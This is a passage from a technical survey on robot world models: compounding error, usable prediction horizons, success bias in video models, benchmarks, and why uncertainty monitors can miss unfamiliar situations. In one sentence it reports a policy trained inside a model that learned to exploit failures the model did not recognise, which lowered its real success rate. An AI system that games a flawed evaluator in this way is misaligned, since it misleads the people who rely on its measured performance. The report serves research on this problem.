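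Here $K_R$ is the most that the reward can change per millimetre, and the sum behind the formula converges only if $\gamma L < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $K_R = 0.01$ and $e = 1$ mm, the bound is 1.3 for $L = 0.9$ and 3.8 for $L = 1$. For $L = 1.05$ it is 76, although the total reward can't exceed 20, and for $L = 1.2$ there is no finite bound. These formulas are a poor way to set safety margins for a real robot, but they show what to measure, namely the one-step error, how fast that error grows during the task, and how much worse the decision gets per unit of error.

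### Short rollouts from real states

Because prediction errors compound with each step, it seems sensible to keep rollouts short, but a short rollout from the start of a task never reaches the grasp. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) solved this in *When to Trust Your Model* by starting rollouts in the middle of real experience. Their method, model-based policy optimization, picks a random state from those the agent has visited, lets the current policy act inside the model for $k$ steps, and trains the policy on the result. For the arm and the cup, a rollout might start from the recorded image at step 14, when the fingers are at the rim, and last five steps. Many such rollouts together cover the whole attempt, and errors compound for at most five steps in each.

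The real recordings contain no model error, so it is fair to ask why anyone should add predicted steps to them. The reason is that an older policy produced the recordings, and the new policy would have acted differently. Let $\epsilon_\pi$ measure how far the two policies' choices differ, and let $\epsilon_m$ be the model's error on the older policy's data. Janner and colleagues derived a guaranteed minimum for the real reward as a function of $k$. Comparing their formula for $k$ and for $k+1$ steps shows that an additional step raises the minimum only if

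$$\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi$$

This is never true, because $\gamma^k$ is at most 1. Taken literally, the theory implies that the model should not be used at all, as the paper acknowledges.

The trouble comes from the $2\epsilon_\pi$ on the right, a pessimistic allowance for how much worse the model becomes when the policy changes. So the team measured the effect. They trained models on one policy's data and tested them, without retraining, on the policies that came later. The error did rise as the policies drifted apart, but it rose more slowly for models with more training data. If $\epsilon_{m'}$ is the model's error under the new policy, the condition for another step becomes

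$$\gamma^k \epsilon_\pi > \epsilon_{m'}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy difference of 0.10 and a model error of 0.09, the best prediction length is 11 steps. If the model error rises to 0.12, it is zero. The model is worth using while its error is smaller than the policy difference, which represents the error from relying on outdated behaviour.

On simulated benchmarks, the method learned faster than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free methods. However, *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) observes that the stored data determine where the model is accurate and where the rollouts start, and that longer rollouts can move further from those data. It proposes adapting the rollouts to an estimate of where the model is reliable, an approach that depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate.

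Short rollouts suit planning and training, but they are much less helpful for estimating how often a policy completes a one-minute packing job, because the answer depends on everything that happens in that minute.

### Some tasks allow longer horizons than others

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) tried to find out which part of the problem contributes most to the error. They built artificial systems with three state variables, in which a number $\rho$ determines whether disturbances eventually die out ($\rho < 1$) or grow ($\rho > 1$). They trained models on 100 runs of each system and tested them on another 100.

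In stable systems, the error soon settled at a steady level instead of multiplying. It grew much larger as $\rho$ approached 1, and above 1 it diverged too fast to plot sensibly. $\rho$ is related to $L$, but it describes long-run behavior, whereas $L$ describes the worst single step. The gripper with errors in position and speed has a $\rho$ of 0.5 and an $L$ of 1.2, which is why its error stays small even though the bound based on $L$ is large.

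Raising the noise from 10 to 15 times the default level also made the predictions about 15 times worse. The type of network and the way the team prepared its data mattered less. The models' relative performance varied a lot between a simulated cart with a pole, a reaching arm and a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers). Lambert, Pister and Calandra also noted that most planners of the time looked 20 to 30 steps ahead, though researchers had done little to check how accurate the models were at that distance.

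These networks were small and predicted only a few numbers, so the ranking of causes may not apply to today's video models. The main result probably does, because an unstable system, such as a balanced pencil, is just as unstable when a larger network models it.

### Stable video and accurate video

Recent video models can generate minutes of stable video, which older ones could not. In a stable video, the robot arm keeps its shape, the cup doesn't dissolve and the picture stays sharp. A prediction is accurate if it matches what would really have happened after the same commands. Anyone can check stability by watching the video, but checking accuracy frame by frame requires a real recording as long as the rollout.

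Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, present a model that runs for more than ten minutes at 15 frames a second on one consumer graphics card. They trained it separately for each task, such as grasping a mug or threading a rope through clips, on about 600 recordings of 200 steps each. During training they added a little noise to the earlier frames so the model would learn to predict from its own imperfect output.

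The paper claims "10-min stable and accurate video prediction" in its opening figure, but the team compared predicted with real video over only 192 steps, or 19.2 seconds. Over that period, the model outperformed four competing models, with an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.8 against 20.8 for the best of them. For the ten-minute predictions, which are about thirty times as long, the paper provides example videos but no error measurements. There is also reason to expect errors in long predictions, because the model keeps its computation constant by discarding old frames once its context is full. If a mug stays hidden behind the arm until every frame that showed it has been discarded, the remaining frames contain no evidence of where it was.

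Some of the other evidence is more useful than the ten-minute videos. The team ran policies in the model and on the real robot for up to 200 steps, or 600 for one task, and average scores in the two settings correlated at 0.85 to 0.99 across four tasks. They also trained policies on demonstrations that people had recorded entirely inside the model. One type of policy scored 87.9% when trained on this generated data and 90.3% when trained on real data. Another, called π0.5, scored 73.1% and 88.8%. So the model is good enough for some purposes over 20 to 60 seconds. These results don't measure how many millimetres the mug is from its correct position. The images are only 128 pixels wide, so if the camera covers 60 centimetres of table, one pixel spans nearly 5 mm.

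*Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) addresses the cause of instability more directly. Engineers usually train a video model on real past frames, but in a rollout it receives its own flawed frames, which it never saw in training. The team had an existing robot model, Ctrl-World, generate up to nine short clips in a row, then 16 alternative continuations from that point. They scored each continuation against the real recording and adjusted the model towards the better ones.

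The test used 70 frames per camera, which the paper counts as about 11 seconds. The signal-to-noise ratio rose from 23.0 to 24.4 for the fixed cameras and from 17.8 to 19.4 for the wrist camera. The improvement was about as large when the team scored only the pixels of the handled objects, so it didn't come from the background alone. The new version was better on about 98% of the test recordings. A simpler method, which also trained the model on its own history but only to match the real frames, came close in a shorter test, scoring 20.2 on the wrist camera against the new version's 20.4. Training the model on its own mistakes may therefore matter more than the elaborate scoring.

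The error still grows with the horizon in both versions. The scores that guided the training are visual and have no term for physical constraints, as Bardhan and colleagues acknowledge. Training a model to recover from its own errors may carry a further risk, because it teaches the model to pull a strange-looking scene back towards a familiar one. If most recordings show an upright cup, the model might also predict that a cup stays upright when it really would have tipped over, which would make its success bias worse. A clean rollout doesn't rule this out.

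A model's predictions are stable if their errors stop growing over successive prediction steps, but they are accurate only if the errors also settle at a low level. For example, a model that always shows the cup safely in the gripper is stable, because its output doesn't depend on the starting error, but it is wrong every time the grasp fails.

### What replanning can hide

Rao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkyJEPA*, built a latent world model for a quadrotor and measured compounding error separately from one-step error. They ran the model twice over the same recording, giving it the true past states at every step in one run and its own predictions in the other. Dividing the second run's error by the first's shows how much the error grows when the model relies on its own predictions. After 60 steps, or three seconds, the ratio was about 1.4 for SkyJEPA and 2.4 for a model that predicts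 the next state directly. An inaccurate model can also have a ratio near 1 if its single-step predictions are bad enough to make the error equally large in both runs.

In open loop, SkyJEPA's average position error was 1.43 metres, against 8.80 metres for the direct model. More than half of this gain came from the component that turns the latent state into positions and angles. It uses the known equations of motion, and the network supplies only corrections. Replacing this component with an ordinary small network raised the same latent model's error to 5.56 metres. A latent model trained differently but with the equations in place did almost as well as SkyJEPA, at 1.53 metres. The paper gives no horizon for these averages, so they rank the models but don't show how far ahead any of them is reliable.

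Despite the model's prediction error of 1.43 metres, the real drone strayed from its path by 0.24 to 0.45 metres on average, at speeds of up to 7.2 metres a second. It planned 0.75 seconds ahead in 15 steps and replanned from a new measurement after each command. With the direct model, the average deviation was 0.39 to 0.61 metres, so a sixfold difference between the models in open loop shrank to a factor of about 1.5 in flight. Frequent replanning made a poor model usable, so good flights are weak evidence that a model's long-range predictions are accurate.

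Fresh observations don't reset the error to zero either. If the camera misjudges the cup's position by $E_0$, the bound becomes

$$E_H \le L^H E_0 + e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

With $e = 1$ mm, $L = 1.2$ and a tolerance of 10 mm, the predictions can be trusted for six steps if the initial state estimate is exact, and for four if it is off by 2 mm.

### Measuring the usable horizon

This suggests that the developer should measure the horizon for each task instead of taking it from a paper. The test needs whole recordings of real runs that were kept out of training, because neighbouring frames of one run are nearly identical. The runs should include failures and come from the policy that the robot will use, or one close to it, because the model's error grows when behaviour changes.

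The developer then divides the task into phases, such as approaching the cup, closing the fingers and carrying it, so that easy motion doesn't hide the errors during contact. Within each phase, they start rollouts from many real frames, feed in the recorded commands, and plot the error against the number of steps.

The error should be measured in units that matter to the decision, such as millimetres between finger and rim, degrees of tilt, or the share of drops that the model predicts correctly. For a video model, a tracking program can measure positions in both the real and the predicted frames. A latent model needs an extra component, a readout, to extract the positions. SkyJEPA shows that the readout can change the result by a factor of almost four, so the developer should test the model with the readout that the robot will use.

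A high percentile of the prediction error is a better guide than the mean to how far ahead a model can be trusted. Lambert, Pister and Calandra plotted the median, 65th and 95th percentiles, though with 100 runs the 95th depends on the worst five. Plotting the error of a trivial prediction, such as "nothing moves", also helps, because a longer rollout adds nothing once the model no longer beats that prediction.

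The table shows what the result might look like. The numbers are invented, and the errors are 95th percentiles.

| Phase | Tolerance | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Usable horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching the cup | 10 mm | 1 mm | 2 mm | 4 mm | 7 mm | At least 16 steps |
| Closing the fingers | 4 mm | 2 mm | 4 mm | 15 mm | 60 mm | 4 steps |
| Carrying the cup | 15° of tilt | 2° | 4° | 9° | 22° | 8 steps |

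A planner with a single horizon should use the horizon for the worst phase, which is four steps, or one second. It should then replan from a new image after every command. A planner can use a longer horizon during the approach if the system can reliably detect which phase it is in and the rollout ends before the grasp.

When an outcome depends on chance, a single recording is not a fair test of the model. If a push tips the real cup left or right equally often, a correct model's predictions will differ from half of the recordings. In such phases, the developer should repeat the same real attempt many times and compare how often each outcome occurs with how often the model predicts it.

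The curve may also show that the usable horizon is too short for the job. To warn of a collision, the model has to predict at least as far ahead as the time the robot needs to notice the danger and stop. To choose a grasp that will hold when the cup is lifted, it has to predict past the moment the cup leaves the table. If four steps don't reach that far, the developer can move the arm more slowly, so that less happens per step, or add intermediate goals, as the V-JEPA 2-AC team did. Otherwise, the model shouldn't be used for that decision.

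## Testing the response to actions and contact

The horizon test replays commands that a real robot carried out. If nearly all of the robot's attempts succeeded, a model can pass the test without having learned what happens when the gripper misses. Planners and developers need the model to predict misses correctly because they also use it to evaluate bad actions.

### Why a missed grasp becomes a success

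Engineers record most robot data to teach policies by example, so they mainly keep the attempts that worked. Suppose the cup rises after the gripper closes in 98 of 100 recordings. A model that always predicts the cup will rise is right 98 times, so learning to predict the two failed grasps barely reduces its training error.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, describe the result as a product of two factors:

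$$p(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}, \text{action}) \propto p_{\text{prior}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}) \times p_{\text{residual}}(\text{video} \mid \text{scene}, \text{action})$$

The first factor reflects what usually happens in such a scene, and the second reflects what the command adds. In the example, the scene alone favours a lift by 49 to 1. Suppose the model has learned that a command sending the gripper three centimetres wide multiplies the odds of a miss by ten. The odds still favour a lift by 49 to 10, so the model shows a successful grasp 83% of the time, although the real cup would stay on the table every time. The networks don't compute the two factors separately, so this is a hypothesis about how they behave.

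Sometimes the camera image doesn't show whether the robot has gripped the object. If the arm hides the fingertips, a model might predict a 98% chance of a lift because the people who made the training recordings rarely missed. That prediction would be far too high for a new policy that misses half the time. Another camera or a touch sensor might fix this, but more recordings of the same kind won't. According to *WorldArena 2.0*, a benchmark that adds touch to video, touch gives direct evidence of contact, force and slip that images can't reliably provide.

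### Replaying recorded failures

The simplest test for success bias is to take recordings of failed attempts, give the model the first image and the commands, and check whether it shows the failure. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built this way. It uses recordings of two types of robot, the AgiBot G2 and YAM, and of human hands, in four tasks: picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. In 275 episodes of about two minutes each, people controlled the robots or did the tasks themselves, and roughly 40% of the attempts fail. In another 60 episodes, a policy controlled the AgiBot.

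Annotators marked the end of each attempt, and a vision-language model wrote statements about the real outcome, such as "the gripper holds the green cup". A vision-language model then judged whether each statement was true of the predicted image.

The team tested seven models, five of them on the robots. In the first 30 seconds of the human-operated AgiBot episodes, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 72.5 out of 100 for correct outcomes, and the other four models scored between 51 and 56. Over whole episodes, GE-Sim 2.0 scored 60.3 and the others scored between 33 and 42. About 60% of the attempts succeed, so a model that showed every attempt succeeding would score about 60 if each attempt had one statement to check.

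Even these scores may be too high. The judge accepted every statement when given the real images, but so would a judge that accepts everything. In a harder check, the team replaced 40 real outcome images with earlier ones that contradicted the statements. A perfect judge would have rejected every statement, reducing the score by 100%. The score fell by 68% on average, which suggests that the judge accepted about a third of the false statements.

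The outcome score also combines successes and failures, so a developer who wants to know the success bias has to count them separately. Suppose 60 of 100 recorded attempts succeeded, and the model shows 57 of those 60 as successes but also 22 of the 40 failures. It agrees with reality in 75 attempts, which sounds tolerable, yet it turns 55% of failures into successes and predicts a success rate of 79% instead of 60%. If it never turned a success into a failure, a policy with a real success rate of $p$ would appear to have

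$$\hat{p} = p + b\,(1 - p)$$

where $b$ is the share of failures shown as successes. With $b = 0.55$, a real gap of 20 points between two policies shrinks to 9 points, even if the bias is the same for both.

It also helps to count wide misses, slips and drops separately, because a model may handle one much better than another. *WorldFailBench* (2026), which scores models on the type and stage of a policy's failures, finds that the most accurate model varies by task.

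### Scoring the object separately from the arm

A robot arm's motion follows almost directly from the command, but a cup moves only if the fingers touch it in the right way. A score averaged over the whole image, or over the arm and the object together, can therefore make a model look better at predicting contact than it is.

Duan and colleagues scored the arm and the object separately. They outlined each in the real frame, searched for the same visual features in the predicted frame, and scored how close those features were to their real positions. In the first 30 seconds of the human-operated AgiBot episodes, the Nano version of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm and 45.4 for the object. An older model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. The arm or hand scored higher than the object for every model in every setting.

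Part of this gap may come from the measurement, because small or plain objects offer fewer features to match. In one of the paper's checks, a set of apparently real frames compared with themselves scored only 69.9 for alignment, so even a perfect prediction may fall well short of 100. But the examples also show real prediction errors. In one, the predicted arm follows the real one closely, with an alignment score of 80.8, but the drawer that the real robot closed stays open. In another, the predicted gripper holds the yellow towel, as the real one did, but the arm and towel follow a very different path.

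Cosmos 3's overall score, which averages outcomes, alignment and the appearance of the arm and object, fell from 53.99 in the first 30 seconds to 26.60 over whole episodes. About half of the fall came from alignment, which dropped from 67.4 to 25.3. This is a severe test because the model starts from one image and follows recorded commands for two minutes. Once the predicted cup is out of place, commands that were right for the real cup will miss it. A closed-loop policy could at least reach for the cup where the model shows it.

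GE-Sim 2.0's score fell much less, from 73.86 to 63.33. The model receives each command as a drawing of the gripper's pose, aligned with the pixels of the image, and Duan and colleagues suggest this may help. However, it had also trained on an earlier AgiBot robot, and on YAM its lead over the next-best model shrank from about 20 points to 7. Developers of GE-Sim 2.0 and DreamDojo also co-wrote WorldOracle, which is another reason to repeat the test on one's own robot.

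### Changing one action in the same scene

A replay can only test failures that somebody has recorded. It also doesn't show whether the model's prediction depended on the command or only on the scene. A developer can check this by giving the model the same starting image with two different commands, one that should work and one that shouldn't. If the model usually predicts the same outcome for both, its prediction doesn't depend enough on the command. This is evaluation under intervention, which Wang and colleagues call the main challenge ahead for world models in manipulation.

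Yang and colleagues used it to measure success bias, which they call optimism bias. They took commands from successful attempts and altered them in six ways:

- halving the commands to the hand partway through, to weaken the grip
- opening the hand while it carries the object
- shifting the hand's movements earlier than the arm's
- shaking the arms during contact
- tilting the wrists by 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees
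- making the arm overshoot by 30%

A vision-language model then compared late frames from the normal and altered rollouts to check whether the object was in the same place and state. If it was, the world model had failed to show the effect of the altered command.

They tested 12 model configurations. The smaller version of DreamDojo showed a different outcome in 48.7% of pairs. After further training on mostly successful recordings of the GR-1 humanoid robot, that share fell to 23.1%, while the share of normal tasks the model completed rose from 14% to 92%. The training had made the model much more likely to show success, whether or not the command should have led to it. The larger version did worse, showing a different outcome in only 12.8% of pairs both before and after the extra training.

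These scores don't measure only success bias. Before its extra training, the larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of normal tasks, yet the judge saw the same outcome in 87% of pairs. Most of those pairs can't be false successes. The object probably failed to reach its goal under either command, which means that the model ignored the change. After the extra training, the model completed 92% of normal tasks and the score was still 87%, but those pairs probably were mostly false successes. Almost all the published scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 pairs per model. That sample is large enough to take the fall from 48.7% to 23.1% seriously, but too small to rank models a few points apart.

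Another weakness is that Yang and colleagues assume the altered commands would fail. They say each change necessarily prevents success under correct physics, but a half-closed hand may still hold a light object, and a tilted wrist may still pick up a cloth. In such cases, the test penalizes a model for correctly predicting success. A developer with a robot can avoid this problem by running the altered commands on it.

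It's also more informative to change a command gradually. The developer could shift the gripper sideways in steps of a centimetre, run ten real grasps at each position, and generate ten predictions for each. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Sideways shift | Real grasps that hold | Predicted grasps that hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10 mm | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
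| 20 mm | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| 30 mm | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 40 mm | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Half of the real grasps fail when shifted by about 18 mm, but half of the predicted ones fail only at about 33 mm, so the model overestimates the tolerable shift by roughly 15 mm. Shuffling the actions wouldn't reveal this error, because that only tests whether the model uses them at all, and this model clearly responds to the command. A planner could allow for the error by choosing only grasps that still hold in the model when shifted by another 15 mm to either side.

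### Why good-looking video is weak evidence

Developers often judge video models by the Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares the overall statistics of a set of generated videos with those of a set of real ones. FVD doesn't check whether each video matches its command. If a model produced perfect copies of the real videos but swapped the successes with the failures, its FVD would be zero, the best possible score.

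Scores that compare each video with its own recording avoid this problem, but they can still miss implausible contact, such as an object rising after a missed grasp. Before its final stage of training, the model in *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) had a signal-to-noise ratio of 22.66 on recorded AgiBot actions, against 19.27 for DreamDojo. But when the team altered the actions, people found implausible contact in 48% of its videos, compared with 16% of DreamDojo's. The final stage reduced DreamTrue's share to 6%, yet its signal-to-noise ratio rose only to 23.06, and a combined score for visual quality fell slightly, from 72.84 to 72.51.

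Khose, Zhang and colleagues benchmarked five video world models as sources of training data for policies. They similarly report that FVD and a related score for still images miss the faults that determine whether the trained policies succeed. They also found that no single vision-language model reliably judges whether a video shows a completed task. The judges have opposing biases, and combining several of them doesn't cancel these out. Before trusting a judge, a developer should therefore count its mistakes on real videos of both successes and failures.

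### Training on altered actions

Li and colleagues wanted to reduce success bias without collecting more failures on a real robot, and they started by correcting the camera positions in the AgiBot recordings. Their model receives each command as a rendered image of the robot, which doesn't line up with the video if the recorded camera position is slightly wrong. The correction reduced the average error in the predicted gripper position from 7.7 to 4.6 pixels, but the corrected model was the one that produced implausible contact in 48% of its videos.

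The next step was counterfactual post-training, which uses actions that nobody carried out. The team took a recorded movement, shifted its end point, and calculated the joint commands needed to reach the new one. The world model then generated several videos of the result. The team had no real video for comparison, but some errors are visible without one, such as a box that hangs in the air after the gripper lets go.

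People labelled such defects in about 45,000 generated videos, and the team trained a second network to detect them. This network scored each new video for defects in the robot, the object and the contact between them. The team then trained the world model to generate videos with fewer defects. For recorded actions, the training also rewarded videos that were close to the real one, so that the model's output wouldn't diverge from what really happens.

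Three annotators checked the result on 160 altered actions. The number of videos with implausible contact fell from 77 to 10, and the predicted arm still followed the commands closely. GE-Sim 2.0 produced 12 such videos without this training, so the difference between the two models is negligible.

A video without visible defects can still be wrong. If the model shows the gripper missing a cup that the real gripper would have grasped, no annotator can see the mistake. The network that scores the videos has the same limitation, and Li and colleagues warn that it may reward incorrect contact when something blocks the view. The network judged contact correctly in 83% of held-out videos.

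A further test compared predicted outcomes with those in a conventional simulator, RoboTwin 2.0. Four policies supplied 240 sequences of actions for three two-armed tasks, each with an easy and a hard version. DreamTrue's predicted success rates were off by 7.08 percentage points on average, against 12.92 for a baseline model. The baseline predicted a success rate of about 9% even where the true rate was close to zero, a sign of success bias. DreamTrue's errors went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

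The paper describes the comparison model for this result only as the baseline, so we can't be sure the post-training caused the improvement. Each success rate is also based on just ten sequences. More importantly, the actions were fixed in advance, so the policies didn't react to the model's images, and the test used no physical robot. The results therefore don't establish that DreamTrue's success rates would be as accurate for real grasps, with real friction and a policy in the loop.

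### Letting the robot make mistakes

The other remedy is to record real failures. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot arm play with objects on a table, largely unsupervised. A vision-language model proposed a task based on the scene, such as pushing an object forward, and a general-purpose policy attempted it. The team varied the wording of the instructions because unfamiliar wording made the policy's behaviour more varied. Joint limits prevented drastic movements, and when an object drifted towards the edge of the arm's reach, the system instructed the policy to bring it back. The arm could run for up to eight hours without anyone present.

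The resulting recordings contained many more missed grasps, slips and collisions than those made by people. To test whether this helped, the team trained the same model on different data and tested it on more than 500 clips from over 20 policies. The table gives LPIPS, a measure of visual difference from the real video (lower is better).

| Training data | Success | Missed grasp | Slip | Collision |
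|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.076 |

Models trained on six hours of robot play had almost the same error on successful attempts as those trained on six hours of human demonstrations. On missed grasps, the error was about 18% lower with robot play. Since the amount of data was equal, the difference must come from what the recordings contained. The table doesn't show how often each model predicted success when the grasp missed, but Yin and colleagues report that false success was the most common fault in predictions by the models trained on human data.

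Unlike the DreamTrue experiments, these included real trials. The team ran 18 policies 20 times each on the physical robot. The success rates predicted by the model trained on robot play had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones. Training on human play gave the worst predictions of policy success, although the table shows that it did better than demonstrations on missed grasps. Yin and colleagues suspect that people at play move too differently from policies. The recordings should therefore contain the kinds of failures that the policies under test will produce, not just any failures.

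The team also trained policies inside the model on two tasks and reports that real success rates improved by up to 65%. A policy trained inside the model based on demonstrations learned to exploit failures that the model didn't recognise, and its real success rate fell.

These results come from a controlled laboratory with a few sets of objects: a bowl with a carrot and a toy bear, some blocks, and a towel. Training on more kinds of objects improved predictions for unfamiliar ones, but Yin and colleagues say that hallucinations remain and that extending the method beyond the laboratory is an open challenge. WorldOracle gives another reason for caution, because models trained on its AgiBot data predicted objects much less accurately than arms, even though about 20% of the attempts in that data were failed or flawed.

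For a developer with one robot and one task, a night of supervised or well-fenced play is still a small experiment. They should hold out some of the recorded failures, and all other clips from the same sessions, from the training data. They can then use those failures to measure $b$ before and after training on the play data.

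## Recognising situations the training data did not cover

Robot play can add many missed grasps to the training data, but it can't cover every object, movement and surface a robot will encounter, such as a wet table. The model's predictions usually look fine even in unfamiliar situations, so developers want a warning signal. This is a number the system computes while the robot works, and it rises when the predictions become unreliable.

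### Three kinds of novelty

Unfamiliar appearance, unfamiliar actions and changed physics differ in how early a monitor can notice them. A monitor can detect an unfamiliar object, such as a transparent glass, in the camera image before the arm moves. It can also detect an unfamiliar command, such as a fast sideways sweep, before the command reaches the motors, but it has to check the command together with the image. For example, closing the fingers at the rim of a mug is common in the recordings, but they may never show the fingers closing when the mug is lying on its side.

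Changes in physical properties are harder to detect. A mug may be full of sand, the table may be wet, or the rubber on the robot's fingers may have worn smooth. If the image and the command both match the training data, no check of the model's inputs can find the change. It can be detected only after the robot acts, when the observed result differs from the predicted one.

### Predicting where a model will hallucinate

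In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) argue that world models hallucinate mainly because of gaps in their training data. If so, developers can predict where hallucination will happen and reduce it by changing the data instead of the network. To test this, they built a dataset of 65,600 recordings (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks, including robot arms, walking figures and Atari games. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and held out the other ten as unseen tasks.

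They distinguish three kinds of hallucination by the part of the model that fails:

- In perceptual hallucination, the encoder and decoder already get the current scene wrong. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model may redraw the player and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data.
- In action-marginalised hallucination, the prediction barely depends on the action.
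- In scene-diverging hallucination, something impossible happens during a rollout, such as the ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

They detect ignored actions with an action-shuffle test. It measures the model's one-step error with the recorded actions, swaps the actions at random between recordings, and measures the error again:

$$\text{shuffle ratio} = \frac{\text{error with shuffled actions}}{\text{error with the true actions}}$$

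A ratio of 1 means the actions make no difference, and Hansen and Wang count the actions as ignored when the ratio is below 1.1. Their model averaged 1.59 on ten tasks from its training data and 1.12 on the ten new tasks, where it behaved almost like a plain video generator.

The paper proposes three warning signals, none of which needs labels or extra training. One decodes the predicted latent state into an image, encodes that image again, and measures how far the code has moved:

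$$u_r = \lVert \hat{z} - E(D(\hat{z})) \rVert$$

Hansen and Wang use three signals to detect situations the training data did not cover. The first is the error left after an image is encoded and decoded, which tends to be larger for images unlike those in the training data. The model builds each frame in several denoising passes, and the second signal is how much its estimate of the finished frame still changes in the later passes. The third is the spread of the results when the model predicts the same step several times from different random noise. All three rise whenever a lot is moving, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the average change from one frame to the next.

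Each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value with the actual rollout error on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames. That is high for signals that take so little compute.

Some of it may come from motion, however. The paper scores a rollout by how much it improves on repeating the last frame, which is hard to do when little moves. The signals are divided by motion, so they are also larger in those scenes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the amount of motion alone scored 0.927 at identifying rollouts that fail to beat the repeated frame, and the three signals scored 0.919 to 0.939. The signals had a clearer lead at identifying ignored actions, scoring 0.868 to 0.887 against 0.803 for motion.

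All of those sequences also came from the training tasks. On the ten new tasks, the quality of the redrawn images fell from 38.3 to 17.3 decibels, meaning the squared pixel error was about 120 times as large. The round-trip signal rose from an average of 1.33 on familiar tasks to 3.86 on the new ones, so it would probably reveal that a task is new. The averages don't show whether it could also identify the worst moments within a new task, which a robot needs once it is working on one.

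Hansen and Wang also tried encoders that other teams had trained on far more varied video. The best, from the video generator Wan 2.1, scored 36.5 decibels on familiar tasks and 36.6 on new ones. A general-purpose encoder may therefore make unfamiliar appearance much less of a problem, but it doesn't help the model predict how an unfamiliar object will move.

### Ensemble disagreement

The best-known warning signal comes from training several networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights. Where the data are plentiful, the networks learn nearly the same answer. Where the data are thin, each one extrapolates in its own way, and the spread between them serves as the signal:

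$$u(z,a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \lVert g_i(z,a) - \bar{g}(z,a) \rVert^2$$

Here $g_i$ is the prediction of network $i$, $\bar{g}$ is the average prediction, and $M$ is the number of networks, often five.

Suppose five networks predict how far a push will move a mug. For a familiar push, their predictions might be 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.6 mm. For a fast sweep, they might be 10, 20, 25, 35 and 60 mm, with a standard deviation of 17 mm. The wider spread shows that the training data don't determine how far the sweep will move the mug, although it doesn't show which network is right, if any.

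Disagreement between the networks measures uncertainty from missing knowledge, which researchers call epistemic, but not uncertainty from chance, which they call aleatoric. If a push tips the mug left or right equally often, five well-trained networks will all give each outcome a probability of one half, so they will agree even though the outcome is unpredictable. A robot may need to avoid both kinds of uncertainty, in which case checking for low disagreement is not enough.

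Disagreement also can't reveal an error that all the networks share. If every recording shows an empty mug, all five will predict that a mug full of sand moves 20 mm, when it actually moves 5 mm.

Training five copies of a video model with billions of parameters is rarely affordable. Teams that work with latent models usually train one world model and add five small networks that each predict the next latent state. Developers use the disagreement among these networks to trigger alarms, decide where to collect data, and penalise uncertain predictions while a policy trains.

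### When the unfamiliar looks like the familiar

The main objection to these signals concerns the latent state. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent latent models used in Dreamer, a widely used family of world models. They trained models on four simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. They then started 50-step rollouts from latent states on which five small networks agreed most and those on which they agreed least. These starting states came from earlier rollouts, some of which ran entirely inside the model. To find the true outcome, they ran the same actions in the simulator.

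Disagreement started high from the unfamiliar states but quickly fell to the level seen from the familiar ones, while the predicted body positions kept moving further from the true ones. Disagreement stayed low from the familiar states, although the error grew there too. The models also predicted more reward than the simulator gave.

Berger and colleagues explain this with an attractor, a region of latent states that rollouts tend to drift into. An unfamiliar state leads to a slightly more familiar one, and after some steps the model is predicting an ordinary scene that has little to do with the real one. That ordinary scene is similar to the small networks' training data, so their predictions agree. An ensemble that predicted positions and speeds directly became unstable when started from an unfamiliar state, and its disagreement stayed high. Berger and colleagues note that their plots of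 the attractor are qualitative, but they measured both the fall in disagreement and the growth in error.

The team chose the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement, so the first reading was bound to be high. The experiment shows that the signal fades during a rollout, but it can't show how many unfamiliar states the signal would miss from the start.

Unfamiliar actions can go undetected in a similar way. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to steer around an obstacle, using only recordings without collisions. Many recordings were made close to the obstacle, but they all showed steering safely away from it. The model therefore learned little about the effect of steering there, and predicted nearly the same next state for a dangerous turn as for a safe one. Because that predicted state resembled the training data, a signal based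 on its distance from the data stayed below the alarm threshold even for large changes in steering. Ensemble disagreement sometimes fell as the steering became less familiar.

The paper derives when this must happen. Suppose that each degree of steering really shifts the outcome by at least $m$, that the predicted outcome shifts by at most $L_F$, and that the model is off by $\epsilon_0$ for a familiar command. For a command $d$ degrees away, the error is then at least

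$$(m - L_F)\,d - \epsilon_0$$

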